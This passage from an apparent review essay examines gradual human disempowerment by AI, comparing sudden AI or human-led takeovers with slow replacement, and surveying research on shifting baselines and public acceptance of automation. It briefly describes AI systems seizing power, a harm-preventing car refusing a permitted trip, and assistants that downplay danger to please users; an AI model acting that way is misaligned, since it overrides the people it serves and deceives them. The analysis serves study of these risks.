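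At the start, a strike by every worker in the country would have cost the government 80 percent of its revenue, but at the end it would cost only 1 percent. A drought could leave too little water for both a large city and the data centres that AI companies run on. At the start, cutting off the city would have ruined the government's finances. At the end, the government would lose little revenue by cutting off the city, but would go bankrupt if it cut off the data centres. Officials might still give the water to the city because they are decent people or because they fear the next election, but they would no longer have a financial reason to.

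Kulveit and his co-authors compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies charge no income tax and provide generous public services, but give citizens little say in government. This fits the paper's account well and shows that people can lose influence without becoming poor. Norway is a counterexample, a democracy with great oil wealth. But it was a democracy long before anyone found the oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a change in how the state raises money, but we can't tell from it whether they would survive once the state didn't need people at all.

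Kulveit and his co-authors suggest taxing AI revenue and giving the money to people. This could keep everyone fed, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI companies.

### How one loss leads to another

People losing influence in one area might try to use their influence in another to get it back. Voters, for instance, could demand a law that reserves certain jobs for humans. But companies that wanted to replace their staff would have a strong reason to lobby against the law, and those that had already done so would have more money to lobby with. They could also pay for media that make human-only jobs look wasteful. If the law passed anyway, the country might fall behind countries without one, and its government would worry about losing investment or being defeated in a war.

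Kulveit and his co-authors answer people who expect humanity to notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They argue that people may well notice, but that economic losses weaken the political means of responding, and political losses make it harder to protect jobs or limit what AI systems do to culture.

Slow replacement can happen without a betrayal, a coup or even a bad decision. A bank replaces its loan officers with AI because its competitors have done so. A ministry lets an AI system draft regulations because it has a backlog. A general lets an AI system choose targets because the enemy's systems react faster than people can. The AI systems do exactly what they are told, and anyone who refuses to use them risks losing customers, elections or battles.

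Slow replacement is hard to organise against. Protesters can gather outside a bank, but the bank can truthfully reply that it would go out of business if it alone kept its staff. The protesters have no deadline to win by, and no single person could give them what they want.

AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators, but people who objected knew when their city would switch and whom to write to. A slow replacement can therefore give people something to oppose if it happens in large, announced steps. The complaint that nobody gets to refuse applies mainly to changes made through many small private decisions, however long they take.

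### Sudden takeovers as a target

If an AI system, or a group of people using one, suddenly seized power, everyone would know something had gone wrong. People who disagreed about almost everything else would have a common enemy. They wouldn't have to argue about whether they were losing control or had agreed to it.

However, a critic of the paper points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that by the time people see an AI takeover or a coup coming, it may be too late to act. Those behind it would also be powerful and work hard to defeat any resistance, whereas in a gradual loss of control there may be nobody trying to stop people from regaining it. The critic considers sudden takeovers more urgent for this reason.

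People are more likely to resist a takeover if they see it, but a well-executed one might stay hidden until it had succeeded. So on this view, sudden change is better than slow change only if people have some warning. A takeover in a single night might meet no opposition, while a five-year replacement that began openly would probably meet more organised opposition than a three-hundred-year one.

### Giving up autonomy for convenience

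In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Krook thinks people would lose control of their lives even if AI systems served their interests perfectly. He expects people to let AI choose their meals, jobs, partners and even votes, at first because they are tired or busy and later because it chooses better. Eventually, anyone who still made their own decisions would have to accept a worse life. People would also get worse at making decisions through lack of practice, giving them another reason to rely on AI.

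Krook's best example is driving. He cites insurance data showing 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers. He then imagines a much more intelligent car, designed to prevent harm, that refuses to take someone to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Refusing might make sense every time it rained, but she could still end up with much less of a life than she wanted.

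Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult's affairs for the adult's own good. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years in one. Her father controlled her money and work while she continued to perform. Krook uses the case to show how disempowering it is to have someone else make all your decisions, even in your interest. But Spears could appeal to a judge, and her fans campaigned for her release. If all of humanity were in a conservatorship, there would be no one outside it to appeal to.

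Krook also claims that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. This is too strong, since airline passengers and surgical patients willingly give up a lot of control for a while. To support the claim, he recalls that American slaveholders defended slavery by saying enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that they sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's remark is a good reason not to treat cheerfulness as proof of contentment, but it doesn't show that someone who asks an AI system what to cook is in a remotely similar position.

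*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, draws a more helpful distinction. It holds that deferring to AI isn't a problem in itself but becomes one when it leaves people with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that aren't authentically theirs. The study also explains that teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values. More and more of society's economically and culturally important work would then serve goals that people don't share.

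The evidence that people are already losing skills is weaker. Krook cites a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals, in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The workers were describing their own effort, and a person can think less about a task without becoming less able to do it.

### When delegation becomes permanent

People have always let others decide things for them, so opponents of gradual disempowerment need to explain when this becomes a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a loss of influence becomes existential, meaning that it permanently destroys or drastically reduces humanity's potential, only when people also lose any realistic means of getting that influence back. This could happen even if every transfer of decisions along the way were reasonable.

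The authors distinguish how much influence people have now, H, from the probability that they will keep or recover it, Q. H runs from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence. Under a military occupation that is about to end, H is low but Q is high. In a country where officials still make most decisions but nobody is learning to do the work of its AI systems, H may be high while Q is falling. A survey of who makes which decisions today would measure only H, so its results could be reassuring until it was too late to prevent a lasting loss of influence.

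They also show how estimates of AI risk can leave out gradual disempowerment. The total risk of an existential outcome is the risk of reaching one through a catastrophe plus the risk of reaching one without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 20 percent chance that humanity would never recover from it, which makes a 1 percent risk. If there is also a 3 percent chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total is 4 percent, and someone who considered only catastrophes would miss three-quarters of it.

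Sienicki and Sienicki require strong proof that a loss of power is permanent. Even a long loss can end, as it did when Spain returned to democracy after 36 years under Francisco Franco. But Franco grew old and died, and his government needed Spaniards to work, so Spain's recovery may be weak evidence that people could regain power in a society that AI systems could run without them.

This account of permanence is a problem for Barnett's defence of peaceful disempowerment, in which the law protects humans who no longer hold much power. Even if the protection worked for centuries, people would have no way to restore it if it later failed.

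### Whether people would go along with it

In an August 2026 critique of these scenarios, Jedlička argues that they are unrealistic because they leave out most of the mechanisms that make societies change course. He attributes this omission to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

People respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may act long before it does, and may blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

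Beliefs like these can lead people to organise. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers did. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom because of it.

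Institutions also make a single worldwide path less likely. Early decisions can last a very long time, as when a British law of 1846 settled the standard width of railway track. Countries start from different places too. The European Union has strong worker protections and may absorb job losses better, while the Chinese Communist Party may keep tighter control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and his co-authors suggest when they call it global and permanent.

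The last mechanism is psychological. People often try to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away, a response psychologists call reactance. An AI system that acts like a strict parent may provoke rebellion. Other people may grow so attached to AI companions that they defend them.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. If this happened, predicting gradual disempowerment could help prevent the disempowerment. Objectors could also answer the complaint that slow change gives them no event to oppose, because a strike or an election can create one.

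These are good reasons to doubt that people would drift into disempowerment without a struggle, but weaker reasons to think they would win. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios needed scripts, and the argument for gradual disempowerment is that people will lose this kind of leverage. The Luddites had less of it, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička acknowledges that the effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves may not continue once AI surpasses human intelligence. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, a government might no longer need the protesters.

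### Whether powerful people would stop it

Some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of AI companies could lose theirs if honest AI advisers were warning them. It argues that they should find it easy to coordinate because there would be few of them.

The critic also doubts that AI systems would end up with most of the money. Because companies can easily make more copies of an AI system, competition could push any wages AI systems earned down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. On this view, wealth and power would go to a small group of humans. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with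 bad goals.

In the online discussion of Kulveit's paper, another reader also expects power to end up with a few humans. One author replies that shareholders already know little about what their companies do. He or she expects the safeguards to start failing over AI rights. The reader answers that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, and asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues to AI gods.

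The readers have the stronger argument, because the paper doesn't describe in detail how the last powerful humans would lose control. But the readers' conclusion is little comfort to anyone else. If a few owners control a state that doesn't need anyone's work, most people have as little power to refuse what it does as they would if AI systems controlled it, and the main difference for objectors is that they would know whom to blame.

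### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

The same critic thinks that work on gradual disempowerment can largely wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it begins, have stronger reasons to solve it as it gets worse, and have powerful AI systems to help them. This is the most direct argument that slowness helps objectors, and it would be decisive if the people who noticed the problem could still act on it.

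People may not notice slow replacement in time to refuse it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of human control could be too subtle to detect until people had already given up their authority. The paper suggests that researchers might infer disempowerment early by following the same institutions over many years, or by using methods like those used to forecast economic trends. But it says the field still needs a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and researchers can't track it reliably until they agree on what to measure.

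Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that well-behaved AI assistants would be enough. One of them imagines several towns in an arms race, each with its own loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace that humans couldn't, or they might only come up with more sophisticated threats. He is unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together, and thinks the disagreement mainly depends on this question.

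People might also not want to know. A commenter on Kulveit's paper proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that gives unwise people what they want won't make them wiser. Someone who would rather not question a cherished belief can use an assistant that never brings it up. The critic who thinks the problem can wait describes a similar scenario when making the strongest case for the paper. In it, people choose AI systems that play down the danger, and they treat anyone who warns them as a threat to their status.

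### When slowness helps objectors

A longer process helps people only if they recognise the danger while they can still stop it. Suppose human influence declines steadily to nothing, and people can reverse the process as long as they still have at least half of it. Their last chance then comes after 150 years in the three-hundred-year replacement and after two and a half years in the five-year one.

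If people recognise the danger once they have lost 40 percent of their influence, they have thirty years to stop the slow replacement but only six months to stop the fast one. That is a strong argument for going slowly, because six months is very little time to build a political movement, let alone reach an international agreement. If they recognise it only after losing 60 percent, they are too late in both cases, even though the slow replacement takes centuries longer.

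Slow replacement is worse for objectors if its slowness delays recognition. Suppose replacement proceeds at a steady rate and can't be stopped once it is half complete. Suppose also that people notice a fast replacement at 40 percent but a slow one only at 60 percent. They then have six months to stop a five-year replacement, but they notice a three-hundred-year one thirty years too late. Whether slow change delays recognition this much is an empirical question.

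Societies could also make slow replacement easier to refuse. A government could hold a vote every ten years on whether AI systems should keep the powers they have gained, which would give objectors a date to organise around. It could also require each ministry to work without its AI systems for one week a year. If officials could no longer manage, the public would find out while some people might still remember how to do the work.

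## Whether people notice and object less when change is slow

The claim that slow replacement gives people no chance to object depends on how people judge change. According to the moving-baseline hypothesis, they compare the present with the recent past, not with how things were when the change began. Their idea of what is normal would then keep adjusting soon after each change, so the total change could become very large without ever looking large. Researchers often call this the boiling frog effect, after the fable of a frog that stays in a pan because the water heats slowly.

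### How a moving baseline works

Suppose AI systems make none of a society's important decisions at first, and their share then rises by 2 percentage points a year. Suppose also that people object once the share is 10 points above what they consider normal. If they consider the starting share normal, they object in year 5.

Now suppose they consider the average of the past five years normal. From year 5 onwards, the shares in those five years are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points below the current share, an average of 6 points. The gap stays at 6 points for as long as the rise continues, so nobody ever objects, even though AI systems make 80 percent of the decisions after 40 years.

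| Year | AI's share of decisions | Gap from the starting point | Gap from the past five years' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 10% | 10 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 20% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 40 | 80% | 80 points | 6 points |

A moving baseline hides only some changes. If the share rose by 3⅓ points a year, the gap would reach 10 points in year 5, when AI systems made about 17 percent of decisions. So people would object to a replacement that took 24 years to reach 80 percent, but not to one that took 40. People who averaged over nine years would object even to the original 2-point annual rise, in year 9. People would also object if the share rose by 10 points once every five years, because they would see each rise all at once, although the total after 40 years would be the same.

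Some people might instead spend their whole lives comparing the present with the world they knew at eighteen. In the three-hundred-year handover, AI's share would rise by a third of a point a year, so a woman who made this comparison would start objecting at forty-eight, after a rise of ten points. Her granddaughter, born fifty years after her, would grow up with a level the grandmother had already objected to, think it normal, and start objecting at forty-eight herself. There would always be older people objecting, but their objections would never accumulate across generations, because each generation would measure change from a later starting point.

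Objecting also has at least three parts, which the example doesn't separate. People have to notice a change, disapprove of it and do something about it. A customer may notice that software decided on her loan application and be glad it took only a minute. Another may hate that software made the decision and still do nothing. Slow change could make any of the three less likely, and most studies measure only one or two.

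### Weather and fish

The best measurements of a moving baseline come from weather research. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and examined how the count depended on that week's temperature and on the county's temperatures over the previous fifteen years. Some places and seasons had warmed more than others, so the researchers could compare people who experienced the same temperature but had different temperature histories.

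People posted more about extreme temperatures, but only while such temperatures were new. A week 3°C colder than the local 1980s average attracted extra posts at first, but no longer did after more than five years of such weeks. The pattern was consistent with people judging temperatures against the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the weather of two to four years earlier counting most.

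The researchers also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. These posts were gloomier in weeks with extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure. The temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on them.

Moore and colleagues then applied this baseline to climate projections for the rest of the century. The projected warming was very large relative to 1981 to 2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and 26 percent of years were cooler than that baseline.

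If the finding about mood carries over to AI, silence about AI won't show that people have come to like it. But posting about the weather is a weak measure of noticing. Someone who no longer tweets about a mild winter may still know that winters were colder when she was a child. Temperatures also go up and down from week to week, which makes a trend hard to see, whereas a bank that replaces its loan officers doesn't bring them back a week later. On the other hand, everybody feels the weather, but few people can see which decisions AI systems make inside a bank or a ministry, and a customer who never knew who decided on her application has no baseline for comparison.

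The length of the baseline doesn't carry over directly either. In the worked example, a baseline that weighted the period from two to eight years earlier equally would produce a gap of exactly 10 points, just enough for people to object. If the more recent years counted for more, the gap would fall below 10 and nobody would object.

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of whether older and younger people have different baselines, or ideas of what a normal natural environment is like. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction, meaning that they saw more decline than younger people did. The pattern was strongest for depleted resources such as fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures.

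The review counted the direction of each result but not its size. Soga and Gaston also warn that fisheries researchers who found no difference between age groups may not have published their results. About 80 percent of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, who have good reason to watch their surroundings closely, so other people may well notice less.

A lower baseline isn't always a mistake, though. Young fishers who don't know how many fish there used to be are missing something that matters to them, while young people who have never heard of a telephone operator probably aren't. Whether it matters that a human role has been forgotten depends on what people lost with it, which can't be determined from a study of baselines.

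### Lakes that no longer freeze

How people learn about a slow change also affects how large it seems. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 participants about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, the temperature group rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 on average, and the lake group rated it at 7.5.

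In a second experiment with 398 participants, the lake and temperature data both changed at a constant rate. But 73 percent of those who saw the lake graph thought there had been a sudden change, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. A statistical model of an ideal observer produced the same error. A run of slightly warmer winters can look like ordinary variation, but because a lake either freezes or doesn't, a cluster of ice-free years looks like a sudden change.

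Facts about AI can be presented in both forms. "AI systems handle 31 percent of loan applications, up from 29 percent" is like the temperature graph, while "no human being will read your application" is like the lake. A government that wanted people to notice slow replacement could publish a list of decisions that no longer need a human signature.

The list might not help much. The difference in ratings was less than one point out of ten, and participants saw eighty years of change on one page, which nobody living through a slow change does. The effect also comes partly from an illusion, so the same technique could make a harmless change look alarming.

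### Pennies in a jar

Unlike the changes in the weather studies, which nobody in particular is causing, replacement by AI involves decisions that other people make. One well-known set of experiments seemed to show that observers tolerate bad behaviour if it gets worse slowly. In the first experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people looked at photographs of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of the amount. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, and they lost $5 if the checked estimate was more than 10 percent out.

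For half the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Everyone saw the same estimates in the last six rounds, but people approved 52 percent of them after the gradual rise and 24 percent after the jump.

In a second experiment, 74 people went through a similar procedure and were then paid to make accurate estimates of their own. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The first group's idea of a normal jar seemed to have moved, though not all the way to $14.

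These results are now weak evidence. Max Bazerman discussed the paper in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors explain where the data in their joint papers came from. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

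Other experiments don't support the idea either. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* describes four in which people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when given the chance straight away than after working up to it through minor ones. These experiments tested people's own behaviour, so they don't directly contradict a claim about observers. But in another study, professional auditors judged executives' decisions no differently when the misreporting had built up step by step. The penny jar results are not good evidence that the public will let AI systems take over as long as they do it gradually.

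### Opinions of AI since 2021

Objections to AI grew in Switzerland as it spread, though they should have faded if people simply got used to it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,514 adults in Switzerland in January and February 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023, after the launch. Both groups rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness or releasing a prisoner.

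Across all seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.87 to 30.09 percent. The share in favour of leaving the decision to humans alone, with no advice from AI, rose from 18.04 to 25.52 percent. Swiss respondents had not become more accepting, although by the second survey 96 percent had heard of ChatGPT and almost half had tried it.

Moving baselines could explain this. ChatGPT arrived suddenly and the Swiss media wrote far more about AI afterwards, so people may have seen a jump and reacted to it. The study can't confirm this, because it has no comparison group that never heard of ChatGPT, and other things also changed in those seventeen months.

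American surveys cover a longer period. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited. The share who said so was 37 percent in November 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in August 2023. It has stayed close to that level since, at 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026 (3,488 respondents). The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 percent over the period.

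Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023. So concern rose sharply when AI suddenly became visible, then stayed level while AI became more common. This matches the worked example, in which a steady rise produces a steady gap. But people may also have made up their minds in 2023 and seen no reason to change them. The trend fits both explanations, but it counts against the simpler idea that people stop worrying about AI once they are used to it.

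*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), based on a repeated survey of Americans, also found that people saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021. Their moral concern for AI systems rose over the same period.

TechRadar (2026) reports from Pew's data that the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, a larger increase than among all adults. If baselines shift between generations, young people should instead be the first to take AI for granted. But these adults can all remember life before ChatGPT, and children who can't are still much too young to take part in such surveys, so the idea about generations remains untested for AI.

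Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026 in which 71 percent of Americans said AI development was moving too fast. The figure was 79 percent among those aged 65 and over, while a third of younger adults thought the pace was about right. The age gap resembles the one among fishers, but older people may have other reasons to be wary of new technology. The poll shows that most Americans have noticed AI's progress. It is weak evidence of how they would respond to a slow replacement, because they don't think they are living through one.

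### Working for an algorithm, and reading a forecast

Unlike repeated surveys, an experiment can separate the effect of contact with AI from everything else that happens over the same period. In February 2023, researchers recruited more than 1,500 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. Some learned that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a human employer had. Some got the task they were likely to want, which paid $3 instead of $1. The workers classified short comments, which contained either good news about AI, bad news about AI or remarks about the fashion industry. The researchers asked them about the use of AI in public policy before the task, after it and several days later.

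Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to the workers' views on AI in public policy, even though it affected how well they worked and how much time they spent. But workers moved towards whatever view they read in the comments, including those who had started out believing the opposite, and the effect was still there days later.

This is limited evidence against the idea that contact with AI is enough to make people accept it. The task took about eight minutes, while the moving-baseline hypothesis concerns years, and someone who had worked under an algorithmic manager for a decade might well think differently. The effect of the comments suggests that information can shift opinions where personal experience doesn't, which is better news for people who want to object to slow change.

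The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether it matters how soon people expect AI to arrive. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes their experiment, run in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, with a different arrival date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

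Taken together, the three forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than the others. Support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed. The results don't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't establish that the two groups differ.

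The study also doesn't test fast against slow replacement, because participants learned when AI was forecast to arrive but not how gradually it would then replace people. Whether it arrives in 2026 or 2060, AI could take every job within a year or spread through the economy over a century. Participants also read only one short text, so their baselines had no time to move.

A proper test would show everyone the same total increase in AI's role, in small steps for some people and in one jump for others. The penny-jar experiment used this design, but none of these studies of AI did.

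### From disapproval to action

Many people who disapprove of AI do nothing about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 to find out why AI had not become a polarising political issue. Among participants who read no political message beforehand, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

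The researchers put real petitions online. About 43 percent of the whole sample said they intended to sign one, and about 3 percent did.

Most of these people had noticed AI and were pessimistic about it, so the failure came at the last stage, when they were asked to sign a petition. How surprising this is depends on how many would have signed a petition about something else. Signing meant following a link to another website at the end of a survey, and many people would drop out at that point whatever the subject. Even three percent would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, by the researchers' calculation.

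The other participants first read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement also became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements had most influence on people who had believed the opposite, so opinions moved closer together. Politicians often raise an issue to divide the public and mobilise their own side, but AI seems poorly suited to this.

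This explanation does not involve the speed of change. People may fail to act on AI because no party has given them a cause to join, even if they see exactly what is happening. A lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that baselines have moved or that people approve.

If people do object less, that may not last. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, reports that AI was not among the twenty issues Americans considered most important, but that a January survey found it rising in importance faster than any other issue. Polling by The Argument, an American magazine, found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. If exposure explains these exceptions, people object once they can see the effects. A slow replacement that reached one industry after another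 might then meet resistance in each, but at different times.

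## What people say they would let AI take over

People's silence about AI doesn't reliably show what they would accept, so several researchers have asked them. Most of the questions are about jobs, where the change is easy to picture, and very few are about human extinction.

### The jobs people would hand over

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School ran the broadest survey about jobs and published it as a working paper in October 2025. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises it. In the survey, 2,357 American adults each rated a random handful of 940 occupations twice. They first said whether they would support automating each job with the AI available at the time, and then whether they would support it if AI could do the job better than humans at a much lower cost.

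A majority of raters supported automation in 30 percent of occupations the first time and in 58 percent the second time. These percentages count every occupation equally, however many people work in it. Each participant rated ten occupations, giving about 25 ratings per occupation, so 13 people could make a majority. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 33 percent for the lower figure, which allows for the limited number of occupations but not for the small number of raters for each. The rise to 58 percent is too large to be explained by the small number of raters, but the result for any single occupation could easily be wrong.

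Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Participants responded to seven statements, one of which was that they would feel betrayed if they found out AI was doing the job. Their answers gave each occupation a score from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the scores:

| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
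|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

About 12 percent of occupations scored reliably above the midpoint of 4, and Friis and Riley call these off-limits. Many of them involve caring for people or leading them spiritually. Judges fit that description less well, but someone might accept that an AI system is more accurate about the law and still want a human to be responsible for the verdict.

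Another 30 percent of occupations fall between the off-limits ones and those with majority support for automation, if all the off-limits occupations are among the 42 percent that never won that support. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives sports medicine physicians and bakers as examples of jobs whose automation leaves people ambivalent. People object much more to AI replacing workers than to AI assisting them. The same article reports that 94 percent of respondents favoured using current AI to help workers do their jobs.

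### Which objections fade

Friis and Riley conclude that people object to AI either because of how it performs or on principle. A passenger who doesn't want AI to plan bus routes because it makes mistakes should drop the objection once the mistakes stop. But if a widow objects on principle to AI conducting her husband's funeral, a more eloquent system won't change her mind.

This predicts that acceptance will rise as AI improves and then level off, with clergy and childcare workers still in their jobs. It also implies that pace matters little to acceptance. If people respond to how good AI is, they should raise the same objections to a replacement that takes five years as to one that takes three hundred, as long as AI is equally capable in both cases.

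The prediction goes further than the survey can support. Friis and Riley questioned people only once, so they know that some objections persist when people imagine better AI, but not that those objections persist over time. People who grow up with AI therapists may not find them repugnant, even if their grandparents did. The survey also didn't test whether people would stick to their more permissive answers. Riley himself says that people may be less comfortable once automation "actually starts happening". Other surveys in the United States and Switzerland found that concern about AI rose after ChatGPT appeared, even though AI was improving. They asked different questions, so they don't refute Friis and Riley, but they make a smooth rise in acceptance less likely.

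Asking the same people twice may also have exaggerated the change. Participants who have just rejected automation and are then asked to imagine that AI is better and cheaper can guess which considerations the researchers have in mind. The scenario also leaves out what happens to the workers.

Some objections that sound practical may be moral. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses a paper by de Mello and colleagues, who found that people who moralised one use of AI, such as art, tended to moralise others, such as legal tools and romantic companions. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42 percent less, and the moral attitude could precede the behaviour by up to 573 days. The blog infers that someone who keeps finding new practical reasons to oppose AI is expressing a moral conviction. That may be true of committed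 opponents, but it can't be true of most people who objected to automation in Friis and Riley's survey, because support grew so much once they imagined that the practical problems were gone.

In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered in May, Chan and Kurtis (2026) plan to ask about 1,500 Americans how much better, fairer or cheaper AI would have to be before they would let it act as a judge or control weapons, with or without human oversight. The answers could distinguish people who would refuse AI in these roles however much it improved from people who would accept it after a very large improvement. The registration contains no results.

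Even if people keep their moral objections to AI doing certain jobs, those objections protect some workers more than others. The occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ a larger share of White and female workers. A government that followed public opinion would therefore do the least to protect many of the lower-paid workers who would struggle most financially if they lost their jobs.

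### Handing over part of a job

People also would let AI do some parts of a job but not others. Downes and her colleagues asked academics and communications professionals how they use generative AI. One lecturer would let it supply the key points for a lecture but not write the whole thing, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Someone in marketing was happy to make infographics with it, but not pictures of products for sale, because customers have to trust what they see.

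*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) covers 1,500 workers in 104 occupations. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* reports that about twice as many of them doubted AI's accuracy as feared losing their jobs. The workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) found that workers are more willing to give up tasks they find less meaningful.

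Similar preferences appear outside work. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks, from finding recipes to getting support in emotional distress, and each person considered nine. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication tasks than health tasks. People who trusted the AI system or expected to save money wanted more automation, while people who thought they would lose something fulfilling wanted less. Privacy worries made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

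Participants who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it. Using AI may make people more willing, in which case acceptance would spread as use did. But people who like the idea are also more likely to have tried it, and a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many of Wheeler's participants wanted AI to do most of a task while they kept the final say. This is role replacement without disempowerment, and it fits a Quinnipiac University poll, covered in RadioLocman's *Poll*, in which only 15 percent of Americans said they would be content with an AI boss. It is less clear how long people would be satisfied with this arrangement. A man who approves every flight his AI system books has the final say, but if he stops checking the alternatives, his approval no longer has much effect on which flight he takes. None of these researchers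 followed up with the same people to see whether they still wanted a say or still used it.

### When the job is one's own

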